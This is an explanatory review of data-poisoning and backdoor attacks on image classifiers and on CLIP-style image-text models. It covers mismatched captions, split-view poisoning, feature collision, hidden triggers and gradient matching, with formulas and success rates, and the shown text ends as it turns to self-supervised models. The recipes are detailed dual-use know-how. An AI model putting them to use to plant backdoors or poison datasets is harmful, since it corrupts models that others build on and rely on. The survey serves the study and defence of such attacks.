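# Image-only poisoning of web-scale datasets, compared with poisoning of image-text models

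## What is data poisoning, and what does it mean to alter only the images?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or changes a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants on chosen inputs. The model usually works normally otherwise. The attacker does not need access to the finished model or the computers that train it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace the first known case to 2006, when researchers poisoned a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008.

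Poisoning is most worrying when nobody checks the data. Laboratories train image models on hundreds of millions of pictures scraped from the web, and Carlini and Terzis (2021) point out in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that these pictures reach the learning algorithm without human review. Some models learn from the pictures alone, while others also learn from the captions found beside them, which an attacker can alter too. Researchers have studied both situations, and they often describe an attack as being on images only or on images and text. These descriptions are less clear than they seem, and explaining why requires some technical background.

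### Labels, encoders and embeddings

A *training set* is the collection of examples that a training algorithm uses to adjust a model's parameters. In supervised learning, each example comes with a *label*, the answer the model should learn to give. ImageNet, the standard labelled set in computer vision, has about 1.28 million training images, each with one of 1,000 class labels. A classifier trained on it learns to assign one of those 1,000 labels to any picture and can't give any other answer.

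An *encoder* is a neural network that turns an image or a text into a vector, which is just a long list of numbers. The vector is the *embedding* of that image or text. The numbers mean little one by one. What matters is which embeddings lie close together, and the usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. A good encoder puts two photographs of beagles near each other and a photograph of a bridge somewhere else.

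People reuse trained encoders for new tasks. For example, someone who wants to sort pictures of birds can run a few thousand of them through an encoder that a laboratory has already trained, then fit a small classifier to the resulting vectors (a *linear probe*, if the classifier is linear). The bird classifier then inherits the encoder's flaws, including any that an attacker planted.

*Contrastive learning* trains encoders without labels by pulling the embeddings of matching items together and pushing the others apart. In image-only training, the matching items might be two random crops of one photograph, while in image-text training they are a picture and its caption.

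### How CLIP learns from captions

Research on poisoned image-text models usually targets CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that map their inputs into the same embedding space, where the similarity between a picture and a sentence can be measured. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it at OpenAI on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. They first tried training a network to predict the words of each caption, but it learned slowly because the text people write alongside pictures varies so much. They then switched to the easier task of matching the pictures in a batch to their captions, which made learning about four times as efficient in their tests.

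Take a batch of $N$ pairs. Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th image and $t_i$ for its caption, and let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the embedding of image $x_i$ and the embedding of caption $t_j$. The batch gives an $N\times N$ grid of similarities, with the $N$ real pairs on the diagonal and $N^2-N$ wrong pairings everywhere else. The *loss*, the number that training tries to make small, is

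$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model gives to an image's stored caption out of all the captions in the batch, and the right-hand fraction is the probability that it gives to a caption's stored image out of all the images. The loss is called *symmetric* because it treats the two sides alike. The temperature $\tau$ is a small positive number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. CLIP learns it along with its other parameters. Radford and colleagues started $\tau$ at 0.07 and capped the scaling factor $1/\tau$ at 100, so $\tau$ never fell below 0.01.

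Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image's own caption competed against 32,767 wrong ones. They suggest thinking of each training step as a small classification problem with 32,768 classes and one example per class, where a caption defines each class. This also helps explain poisoning, because the caption acts as the label does in supervised learning. *Generative Models* (2026) notes that the only supervision is which items form a pair. The formula does not check whether caption $t_i$ correctly describes image $x_i$. If a photograph of a dog is paired with a caption about a cat, their similarity is on the diagonal, and training raises it.

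### A zero-shot classification, worked through

Once trained, CLIP can sort pictures into classes without having seen any labelled examples of the task. This is *zero-shot classification*. The user writes a description for each class, typically with the template "A photo of a {label}.", embeds the descriptions with the text encoder, and picks the one that lies closest to the picture. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet in this way without using any of its labelled training images. (They also found that it helps to write 80 differently worded templates for each class and average the embeddings.)

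Suppose a picture of a dog has the following similarities to three descriptions. The similarities are made up, and the probabilities are calculated from them with $\tau=0.01$.

| Description | Cosine similarity | Similarity divided by $\tau$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a dog." | 0.27 | 27 | 87.9% |
| "A photo of a cat." | 0.25 | 25 | 11.9% |
| "A photo of a basketball." | 0.21 | 21 | 0.2% |

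The first probability is $e^{27}/(e^{27}+e^{25}+e^{21})$, or $1/(1+e^{-2}+e^{-6})\approx 0.879$. With $\tau=0.07$ the dog would still win, but with only 46%.

If the similarity to the cat description rose from 0.25 to 0.30 and the others stayed the same, the classifier would answer "cat" with a probability of about 95%. An attacker who wants this picture misclassified therefore only has to shift one similarity by a few hundredths.

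The same example shows how a false caption produces that shift. Suppose the three descriptions are the captions in a training batch of three. If the picture is stored with the dog caption, its image-side term in the loss is $-\ln 0.879\approx 0.13$, and training has little left to correct. If an attacker has paired the picture with the cat caption instead, the term is $-\ln 0.119\approx 2.13$. Training pulls a picture and its stored caption together with strength $(1-p)/\tau$, where $p$ is the probability that the model currently gives to that caption. The pull toward the false cat caption is therefore about seven times as strong as the pull toward the true dog caption ($0.881/\tau$ against $0.121/\tau$). The real loss also has a caption-side term and uses far larger batches, but a pair to which the model gives a low probability still moves it more than a pair to which it gives a high one.

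### The vocabulary of attacks

*Targeted poisoning* makes the model misclassify one particular input, which the attacker does not alter at test time. For example, the attacker might pick one photograph of a dog and try to make any model trained on the poisoned data label it a basketball.

A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears whenever the input carries a *trigger*, which can be a pattern, an object, a word or a phrase. The simplest trigger is a small checkerboard patch in the corner of a picture. Others are too faint to notice, and *CleanCLIP* (2023), a paper on defending CLIP, tests both visible and invisible kinds. As *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) describes them, targeted and backdoor attacks on CLIP both inject image-caption pairs whose captions name the attacker's chosen class. The targeted attack aims at one test picture, whereas the backdoor attack uses random pictures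 that all carry the trigger.

A backdoor lets the attacker choose the victim input later, but the attacker must then be able to put the trigger on it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. They also list *availability* poisoning, a different attack that degrades the whole model. It is comparatively easy to notice because the model's ordinary accuracy drops.

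The *poisoning rate* is the number of poisoned examples divided by the size of the training set. Three poisoned images in a set of three million give

$$\frac{3}{3{,}000{,}000}=0.000001=0.0001\%,$$

or one in a million. Percentages this small are easy to misread by a factor of ten. They also hide the amount of work involved, since 0.0001% of CLIP's 400 million pairs would be 400 images. A rate therefore needs the absolute count beside it, and the count needs a unit, because one picture can have several captions. Yang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, for example, poison 25 samples in one of their datasets, which come to 125 pairs.

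The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts or test inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result. A targeted attack on one picture either works or fails, so researchers need many target pictures or many trained models to calculate a percentage. With a backdoor, they can train one poisoned model and test the trigger on thousands of images. A 60% success rate therefore comes from rather different experiments in the two cases.

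*Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a survey, finds that most attacks assume an attacker who can poison only a small fraction of the data or, where many participants train a model jointly, control a few of them. Papers differ more on how much the attacker knows about the victim. *Better Safe than Sorry* assumes that the attacker knows the model's structure and training settings, and allows at most 0.05% poisoned data for targeted attacks and 0.15% for backdoors (1,500 and 4,500 examples in a set of three million). *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assumes no such knowledge. Its attacker uploads between 1 and 10,000 samples, with no guarantee that the dataset's builders will include them.

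A few papers assume a much more powerful attacker. In *BadCLIP++* (2026), the attacker has complete control of the training process, like a company that publishes a finished model with a backdoor inside. That attacker also uses poisoned pairs but can adjust the model's parameters directly, so success rates from such a study are not comparable with those of an attacker who can only put files on the web.

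### What the attacker can change

An attack on CLIP may be called "image-only" because the attacker can change image files but not the labels or captions stored with them. This is *image-only access*, and it occurs in practice. Publishers of very large datasets often release a list of web addresses with captions, and anyone who wants the dataset downloads the pictures later. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) study what they call *split-view poisoning*, in which an attacker changes what a listed address serves after the list has been released. The attacker can substitute any picture but can't change the captions, because they are in the published list.

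An attacker with *paired access* chooses both the image and its caption, as anyone does when publishing a web page with a picture and some text. The attacker in *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) has this access, and adds a visual trigger to the image and writes the caption by inserting the target class into a template sentence.

The attacker may also change only the captions, or only which image goes with which caption. In ToxicTextCLIP's attack on a single picture, Yao and colleagues give the unaltered picture captions written to suit another class. Yang and colleagues change only the pairing, attaching existing sentences about sheep to existing pictures of aeroplanes without altering either.

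*CleanCLIP* tests attacks that require different kinds of access to the training data, which is Conceptual Captions, a set of about three million captioned web pictures. Most of the attacks add a trigger to 1,500 randomly chosen images, about 0.05% of the set, and replace each caption with one for the target class. One variant instead adds the trigger to 1,500 images whose true captions already contain the word "banana", and leaves the captions unchanged. Someone who could alter only the images could carry out only the banana variant, and would have to find 1,500 suitable pictures.

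The banana variant is also a *clean-label attack*, one in which the poisoned images still match their label or caption in the eyes of a person. For labelled datasets, the literature more or less equates "clean-label" with "image-only access". Vassilev and colleagues, for example, define clean-label poisoning by the attacker's lack of control over the labels. On a captioned web dataset, however, an attacker who can change only the images can still create a *mismatched pair*, an image stored with a caption that describes something else. The split-view attacker can do this by taking an address whose caption mentions an apple and making it serve an unrelated picture. Anyone who looked at the pair would see the mismatch, so it makes more sense to keep "clean-label" for poisoned examples that would look correct to a person.

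Carlini and Terzis construct their targeted attack by adding pairs $(x',c)$, where $x'$ is the picture they want misread and each $c$ is a caption that names the wrong class. A split-view attacker can produce the same kind of pairs by serving $x'$ at addresses whose captions already name that class. The loss depends only on the pair, so it is the same whether the attacker supplied both the image and the caption or just the image. Image-only access does limit the choice of captions, because the attacker can't write them and has to find suitable ones already in the list, at addresses that are open to takeover.

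### What the attack aims at

"Image-only" can also mean that the attacker wants to corrupt only the model's image encoder. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and training on a mismatched pair can change both. Training can bring the embeddings of a dog picture and a cat caption together by moving either embedding or both. As Carlini and Terzis observe, any of these changes will lower the loss, because it depends only on how similar the embeddings are.

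For the model's users, the difference is large. If the picture's embedding moves, the model misclassifies that picture, and so may any classifier later built on the image encoder. If the embedding of "A photo of a cat." moves, it affects every comparison between a picture and that sentence, but not people who use only the image encoder. An image search engine uses both encoders, so an error in either can make it return the wrong pictures.

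Carlini and Terzis target the image encoder because most earlier poisoning research dealt with images, and they say they have confirmed that an attacker can also target the text encoder. The attacker in their setup chooses captions, even though the target is the image encoder.

In their abstract a year later, Yang and colleagues contrast their study with previous work "only poisoning visual modality". They mean the paper by Carlini and Terzis, the only one on poisoning multimodal models that they know of. In that paper's targeted attack, false captions poison the model and the images can stay unchanged, so a reader of the abstract could easily come away with nearly the opposite idea, that Carlini and Terzis altered only the images. Yang and colleagues make their meaning clear in the introduction, where they criticize the earlier study for concentrating on image encoders and image classification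 and neglecting the language side as a target.

Then in 2025 Yao and colleagues classified the same paper by Carlini and Terzis, along with Yang and colleagues' paper, under earlier "text-oriented" attacks because both replace captions. The literature therefore describes one attack as both visual and textual. Both labels are defensible, since "visual" refers to the attack's target and "textual" to the attacker's access, but they are useless for comparing attacks unless the reader knows which is meant.

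| Paper | What the attacker can change | What the attack aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | Image and caption: the attacker adds whole pairs | Image encoder |
| Yang and colleagues | Which existing caption goes with which existing image | Both encoders, by way of text searches for images |
| Carlini and colleagues | Image file only; the captions are fixed | Image encoder |

The two papers with the same entry in the right-hand column differ in the middle one. Carlini and colleagues note in a footnote that their attacker controls only the images, while Carlini and Terzis let the attacker modify both images and captions. Both attacks aim to bring the embeddings of certain fixed images close to the embeddings of chosen text labels.

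What the attacker can access matters most when comparing the strength of image-only poisoning with that of poisoning with text. An experiment by Carlini and Terzis is often cited as an attack on the visual side, but it cannot show what someone with access to only the image files could do. Access also determines which precautions work. A dataset's publisher could record a fingerprint of each picture and have downloaders check it, which would catch someone who swaps the file behind a listed address. The check would not catch an image-text pair that was already false when the publisher collected it.

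## How did altered images mislead classifiers trained on labelled data?

In the first backdoor attacks on image classifiers, the attacker changed both the pictures and their labels. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied some of the images in MNIST, a set of 60,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They lit up one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copy a false label and added it to the training set. The resulting network's error rate on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on clean images. When the pixel was lit, the network gave the attacker's chosen label more than 99.9% of the time, for each of the 90 possible pairs of true and false digits. The attack still worked when only 10% of the training images, roughly 6,000, had the lit pixel.

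Gu and colleagues then tested road signs, using a set of 8,612 images from the United States. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The poisoned model classified over 90% of stop signs with any one of these triggers as speed-limit signs. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

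In these experiments, the attacker trains the model, as a cloud company might for a paying customer. In some of the MNIST runs, the poisoned network trained properly only after the researchers adjusted the training settings, which an outsider could not do. The experiments show that an ordinary network can hold a backdoor without losing accuracy, but they give less evidence on whether someone who can only add data could plant one.

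In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues studied an attacker who knows neither the victim's model nor its training data and can only add a few falsely labelled pictures to the training set, as a dishonest employee might. The model is a face recognition system trained from random initial parameters on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people.

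In the simplest version, the attacker makes five slightly noisy copies of a photograph of one person and labels them with someone else's name. These five images make up about 0.0008% of the training set. In all ten repetitions, the trained system gave the false name to the original photograph and to new noisy copies of it.

A trigger that works on any face took more images. One design blends a pattern $k$ into a picture $x$:

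$$x'=\alpha k+(1-\alpha)x.$$

The attacker can use a small $\alpha$ in the training pictures, where someone might notice the pattern, and a larger one at test time. With a pattern of random noise, 115 training pictures at $\alpha=0.2$ gave a 97% success rate when the test pictures had $\alpha=0.5$. The attacker can also draw glasses onto the face. With purple sunglasses, 57 training pictures gave a success rate of about 90%, even when the glasses in those pictures had only 20% opacity. Black-framed reading glasses at the same opacity did much worse (7% in one test with 57 pictures), which Chen and colleagues attribute to their covering less of the face.

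Five of the researchers' friends also posed in real glasses. For two of them, real sunglasses fooled the classifier every time after it was trained with 40 poisoned pictures, 20 of which were photographs of the other four friends wearing the sunglasses. For the other three, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned pictures.

These counts are small relative to the dataset's 600,000 images, but the poisoned images are all labelled with one person's name. The average person in the dataset has about 470 images, so adding 115 poisoned ones would make them roughly a fifth of the images under the target's name, though only 0.02% of the whole set. The model therefore trains on many examples in which this person's face sometimes appears with a strange pattern.

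### Why researchers turned to correctly labelled images

A stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign is easy for a person to spot. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed that a person would need to check only a small part of a dataset to find such images. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images (colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes, and poisoned 100 of them using the BadNets method. They then trained a classifier on 1,024 clean examples and used it to rank the images in the poisoned set by how badly each fitted its label. About 20 of the 100 poisoned images were among the worst 300, and finding any one of them would reveal the trigger.

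Attackers often have no control over the labels, because the owner of a dataset collects the pictures first and has people label them afterwards. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who could leave pictures on the web and wait for someone to scrape them. People will label a picture of a dog "dog", so the attacker needs a picture that looks like a dog and is correctly labelled, but still makes the model wrong about something else.

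Clean-label attacks originated with classifiers trained on labelled data. They are necessary because human labellers, rather than the attacker, choose the labels. An attacker who could set the labels could simply add the target picture to the training set with the wrong label, and a large enough network would memorize it. The clean-label attacks below try in different ways to get a similar effect without changing the labels.

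### Feature collision

An image classifier can be thought of as two parts. The early layers turn a picture into a vector of *features*, much as an encoder does, and the last layer draws boundaries between classes in the space of those vectors. Two pictures that look quite different to a person can have nearly the same features.

Shafahi and colleagues exploit this with a method called *feature collision*. The attacker picks a target picture $t$, say a fish, and an ordinary picture $b$ from the class that the fish should end up in, say a dog. The poisoned picture is

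$$p=\arg\min_x\;\lVert f(x)-f(t)\rVert_2^2+\beta\lVert x-b\rVert_2^2,$$

where $f(x)$ is the feature vector of $x$. The first term is small when the features of the poison match those of the fish, and the second is small when its pixels match those of the dog. The number $\beta$ sets the balance between them. Starting from the dog picture, the attacker repeatedly changes the pixels a little to bring the features closer to the fish, then moves them part of the way back toward the original dog.

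In a made-up example, feature vectors have only two components, $u$ and $v$. Ordinary dogs are at $(0,0)$ and ordinary fish at $(4,0)$. Suppose the last layer always separates the two classes with the straight line that leaves the widest gap between them. On clean data that line is $u=2$, so the target fish, at $(3.2,3)$, is on the correct side.

The features of the dog picture $b$ start at $(0,0)$, so the first term of the objective is $3.2^2+3^2=19.24$. If the attacker moves them to $(3,3)$, the term falls to 0.04. This lowers the objective as long as the pixel term stays below 19.2. A person still sees a dog and labels it "dog", and the victim retrains the last layer with this one extra image. The widest gap now lies around the line $u-v=2$.

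| Image | Features | Training label | Clean model (fish if $u>2$) | Poisoned model (fish if $u-v>2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | (0, 0) | Dog | Dog | Dog |
| Ordinary fish | (4, 0) | Fish | Fish | Fish |
| Poison, which looks like a dog | (3, 3) | Dog | Fish | Dog |
| Target fish | (3.2, 3) | Not in the training set | Fish | **Dog** |

The decision boundary rotated by 45 degrees to put the poison on the dog side, so the classifier also labels the target fish a dog. The classification of ordinary dogs and fish did not change.

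Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of Inception-V3, a network already trained on ImageNet, to tell dogs from fish using 1,800 pictures. They added one poisoned picture (0.06% of the set) to make the network misclassify a chosen target picture. The attack succeeded for all 1,099 targets they tried, rotating the decision boundary by an average of 23 degrees. Ordinary accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%.

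Shafahi and colleagues achieved a 100% success rate with a single picture, in conditions that were nearly ideal for the attack. The retrained layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every image, however unusual. They point this out and don't expect 100% success in general. The attacker also had to know the network and its exact weights, though not the training data. An attacker could plausibly have this knowledge when the victim reuses a well-known public network and leaves most of it frozen.

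Feature collision works less well if the victim retrains the whole network. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small version of AlexNet, an older image classifier. They *fine-tuned* the full network, which means they started from trained weights and let every layer change. One poisoned picture no longer worked, because the early layers changed until the poison had the features of an ordinary member of its labelled class, and the boundary hardly moved. In the example above, the poison would move back from $(3,3)$ toward $(0,0)$, and the target fish would stay where it was.

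The attackers overlaid a copy of the target on each poisoned picture, at 30% opacity, to make it harder for the network to separate the two. With 50 such pictures (0.1% of the training set), the network classified a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. It's debatable whether this still counts as clean-label, because the pictures contain a faint bird, though a labeller would probably label many of them "dog".

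Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, went after the other weakness, which is that the attacker has to know the victim's network. The method, *convex polytope*, surrounds the target with several poisons in feature space, so that

$$f(t)\approx\sum_j c_j f(p_j),\qquad c_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j c_j=1.$$

If the equality holds exactly, the target lies between the poisons, so any straight boundary that puts all the poisons on the dog side puts the target there too. The attacker builds the poisons against several networks at once, hoping the arrangement will also hold in a network they haven't seen.

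### Triggers on correctly labelled images

The obvious clean-label backdoor attack, which puts the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, barely works. For instance, to make the model answer "bird" whenever it sees a checkerboard, the attacker adds the checkerboard to pictures of birds. When Turner and colleagues tried this attack on CIFAR-10, only one of the ten classes gave a success rate above 50%, even with the trigger on 1,250 of the 5,000 images in a class. On the same dataset, 75 images with false labels were enough for a strong backdoor.

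The explanation is that the model can already recognize the birds from their shape and colour, so it has little reason to learn anything about the checkerboard. Turner and colleagues therefore made the birds harder to recognize. Their more effective method takes a separately trained classifier with loss $\mathcal{L}$ and parameters $\theta$, and looks for a small change to the picture $x$ that makes its correct label $y$ seem as wrong as possible:

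$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}=\arg\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(x',y,\theta).$$

The attacker then adds the trigger to the altered image $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ and keeps the true label. The limit on the alteration, $\varepsilon$, keeps the picture recognizable. It is set to 300 in Euclidean distance, or about 5 units per colour value (on a scale from 0 to 255) if the change is spread evenly over the image.

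With 75 altered images, or 0.15% of the training set, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes. The attacked model was a ResNet, a common kind of image classifier, trained from scratch. The main version of the attack assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, the training procedure and the kind of data. A weaker version, with changes crafted on a different architecture and dataset, was less successful but still worked better than the naive attack.

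Turner and colleagues also checked the explanation by removing the checkerboard trigger from the poisoned training pictures and measuring the finished model's loss on them. The loss was high, even though the model had classified the same pictures correctly with the trigger present, showing that it had come to depend on the trigger.

A trigger in one corner was almost useless against classifiers trained with *data augmentation*, the common practice of training on randomly cropped and mirrored versions of pictures. Copying the trigger into all four corners solved the problem. A much fainter trigger could also be used in the training pictures, but the attack then needed about 300 altered pictures (0.6%) instead of 75. At test time the attacker can go back to a fully visible trigger, which worked almost always in every case where the faint one had worked more than 20% of the time.

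Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, kept the trigger out of the training data altogether. They apply feature collision to a backdoor. Let $\tilde{s}$ be a picture with the trigger pasted on, and $c$ an ordinary picture from the class that the attacker wants the model to answer. The poison $z$ solves

$$\min_z\;\lVert f(z)-f(\tilde{s})\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert z-c\rVert_\infty<\varepsilon.$$

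The constraint prevents any colour value from changing by more than $\varepsilon$, which is set to 16 out of 255. The poison looks like $c$ and has the correct label, but its features resemble those of a picture with the trigger. The optimization varies both the picture and the trigger's position so that the attack works for new pictures and for a trigger in any position.

"Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks" tested its method on pairs of ImageNet classes, retraining only the last layer of AlexNet on 800 clean images per class plus 100 poisons (a poisoning rate of 5.9%). The model was still 98% accurate on clean images, but its accuracy fell to 44% on pictures from the attacked class when they contained the trigger. The same number of openly mislabelled pictures with a visible trigger lowered it to 42%, so hiding the attack barely weakened it in this test.

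Like the attack by Shafahi and colleagues, this one depended on a frozen network that the attacker knew. In a variant that used features from an earlier layer, accuracy on triggered pictures was 50% if the victim retrained only the last layer and 65% if the victim retrained the last three. The attack also became harder with more classes. On a classifier with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the success rate was 36% with 400 poisons and 63% with 1,000 poisons.

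### Gradient matching

Both kinds of feature collision require the model's features to stay roughly fixed. A model trained from scratch starts with no learned features, and those it develops depend partly on the poisoned images.

In principle, the attacker faces two nested optimization problems. The inner problem is the victim's training, which turns a dataset into a model, and the outer one is the attacker's search for pixel changes that make that model misclassify the target. Solving this exactly would require tracing the effect of every pixel through the entire training run. *MetaPoison* (2020) approximates it by simulating a few training steps at a time on many partly trained models, and reports the first clean-label success against deep networks trained from scratch. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) calculated that one such attack with 24 models takes as much computation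 as 8,893 passes through the training data.

Geiping and colleagues found a method that needs less computation. A network learns by *gradient descent*. For each batch of examples, it computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in parameter space that raises the loss fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way. If the attacker could add the target picture with a false label, its gradient would push the model toward the mistake. The attacker can't do this, but may be able to alter correctly labelled pictures so that their gradients point in nearly the same direction.

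Let $F(x,\theta)$ be the output of a network with parameters $\theta$ for the picture $x$. Write $x^t$ for the target picture, $y^{\mathrm{adv}}$ for the false class, and $\Delta_i$ for the change to the $i$-th of $P$ training pictures, which have the correct labels $y_i$. The two gradients are

$$g_t=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta),y^{\mathrm{adv}}\big),\qquad g_p=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i\big),$$

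and the attacker minimizes

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{g_t\cdot g_p}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert}.$$

This is one minus the cosine similarity from the previous section, applied to gradients instead of embeddings.

Suppose the network had only two parameters, with $g_t=(3,4)$ and $g_p=(4,3)$. The cosine is $24/25=0.96$, so $\mathcal{B}=0.04$. A small training step of size $\eta$ along $-g_p$, using the altered but correctly labelled pictures, lowers the loss for the attacker's false answer by about $24\eta$. Training on the mislabelled target itself would lower it by about $25\eta$.

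The attacker computes all this on a single clean network that has already been trained, without simulating the victim's training. The gradients would have to agree throughout that training, which nobody can guarantee in advance. But when Geiping and colleagues measured the agreement during a victim's training run, it stayed positive with the poisoned data and turned negative with clean data.

Attackers also had to deal with data augmentation, where the victim crops or flips images during training. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images (1%), augmentation reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 33%. When the attacker also applied random crops and flips while crafting the poisons, the rate rose to 91%.

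Geiping and colleagues altered 0.05% of ImageNet's training images, about 640 pictures, changing no colour value by more than 8 out of 255. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the resulting dataset misclassified the target image 80% of the time. Each of their experiments covers only ten randomly chosen targets, so the figure is rough. Crafting the poisons took less than four hours on one graphics processor. The team estimates that MetaPoison would have needed over 500 days.

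The attacker in that experiment knew the victim's architecture but not its initial parameters or the order of the training data. The attack was weaker when the architecture was unknown. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing its architecture. They poisoned 0.1% of the images (about 1,280) and allowed much larger changes to pixel values, up to 32 out of 255. The false class was the model's top prediction in one of five runs and among its top five predictions in all five.

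*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) extended gradient matching to backdoors. The hidden triggers of Saha and colleagues had failed against networks trained from scratch. In *Sleeper Agent*, the attacker also selects which images to poison and retrains their own model while crafting the changes. The paper reports success on ImageNet and against models unknown to the attacker.

### The same attacks under common test conditions

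The success rates so far come from very different experiments.

| Attack | What the victim trained | Training images | Poisoned images | Success rate | What the attacker knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision (Shafahi and colleagues) | Last layer only | 1,801 | 1 (0.06%) | 100% | Network and weights |
| Feature collision with overlay (Shafahi and colleagues) | All layers, from trained weights | 50,000 | 50 (0.1%) | About 60% | Network and weights |
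| Trigger on hard-to-recognize images (Turner and colleagues) | All layers, from scratch | 50,000 | 75 (0.15%) | Over 50% for half the classes | Architecture, training method, kind of data |
| Hidden trigger (Saha and colleagues) | Last layer only | 1,700 | 100 (5.9%) | 56% | Network and weights |
| Gradient matching (Geiping and colleagues) | All layers, from scratch | 1.28 million | About 640 (0.05%) | 80% | Architecture |

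In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) set out to compare such attacks fairly. They first recreated the original tests as closely as they could on CIFAR-10, running 100 trials of each attack. Under these conditions, feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials, convex polytope in 88%, the attack by Turner and colleagues in 86%, and hidden triggers in 69%.

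Further tests changed one condition at a time. The original tests of feature collision and convex polytope had used victims trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent, and no data augmentation. With the more usual stochastic gradient descent and with augmentation, the success rate of feature collision fell to 51% and that of convex polytope to 19%. Hidden triggers' success rate fell as low as 18% when the victim was a ResNet-18 instead of a modified AlexNet. These are ordinary choices that a victim might make without knowing about poisoning, let alone trying to defend against it.

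Some of the "clean" pictures were also visibly damaged. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a cat made unrecognizable by the feature collision attack and an aeroplane covered in noise by the convex polytope attack. When they limited every attack to changing pixel values by at most 8 out of 255, all became less effective.

The hardest part of their benchmark combines that limit with training from scratch, using 500 poisoned images (1% of CIFAR-10). Geiping and colleagues ran gradient matching on it and compared their results with the earlier ones. The attacker crafted the poisons on a ResNet-18 in every row but the last, so the other two columns test whether the attack also works on a different architecture.

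| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Convex polytope | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Trigger on hard-to-recognize images | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Hidden trigger | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| Gradient matching, one model | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Gradient matching, two models of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Only one of the four older attacks, by Turner and colleagues, was designed for victim models trained from scratch, so the failure of the other three is not very surprising. Turner and colleagues' attack probably failed partly because the tight limit on pixel changes also applies to the trigger in the training images, and they had needed more images when the trigger was faint. Gradient matching is clearly the strongest of the group, but even it fails more often than it succeeds under these conditions.

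Schwarzschild and colleagues also warn against comparing attacks by poisoning rate, because the same percentage can give very different success rates on datasets of different sizes. This matters when applying these results to web-scale data, because the experiments used far smaller, curated datasets. Turner and colleagues tested only on CIFAR-10. Shafahi and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and fewer than 3,000 ImageNet pictures, and most of the experiments by Saha and colleagues used a couple of thousand images at a time. Chen and colleagues used face images from YouTube that other researchers had already cropped, aligned and labelled. The largest test used the full ImageNet, which is about 300 times smaller than the set of 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP.

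These experiments, which date from 2017 to 2021, showed that a correctly labelled picture can corrupt a classifier, and that the effect can survive training from scratch on more than a million images. None of them tested a dataset of hundreds of millions. Every attack also relied on the class label attached to the poisoned picture, and a model that learns from unlabelled images has no such label to exploit.

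## How did altered images mislead models trained without labels?

Nobody looks closely at the pictures in a large unlabelled dataset. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) give the example of SEER, a model that learned from a billion public Instagram images, which they are sure no person ever inspected. Checking such a dataset would take about as much work as labelling it. Carlini (2021) points out in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* that it would also remove the reason for using unlabelled data.

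This makes it easier to get a poisoned picture into the training set. But without labels, the attacker can only choose what the pictures look like, and has to get the model to make the false connection on its own.

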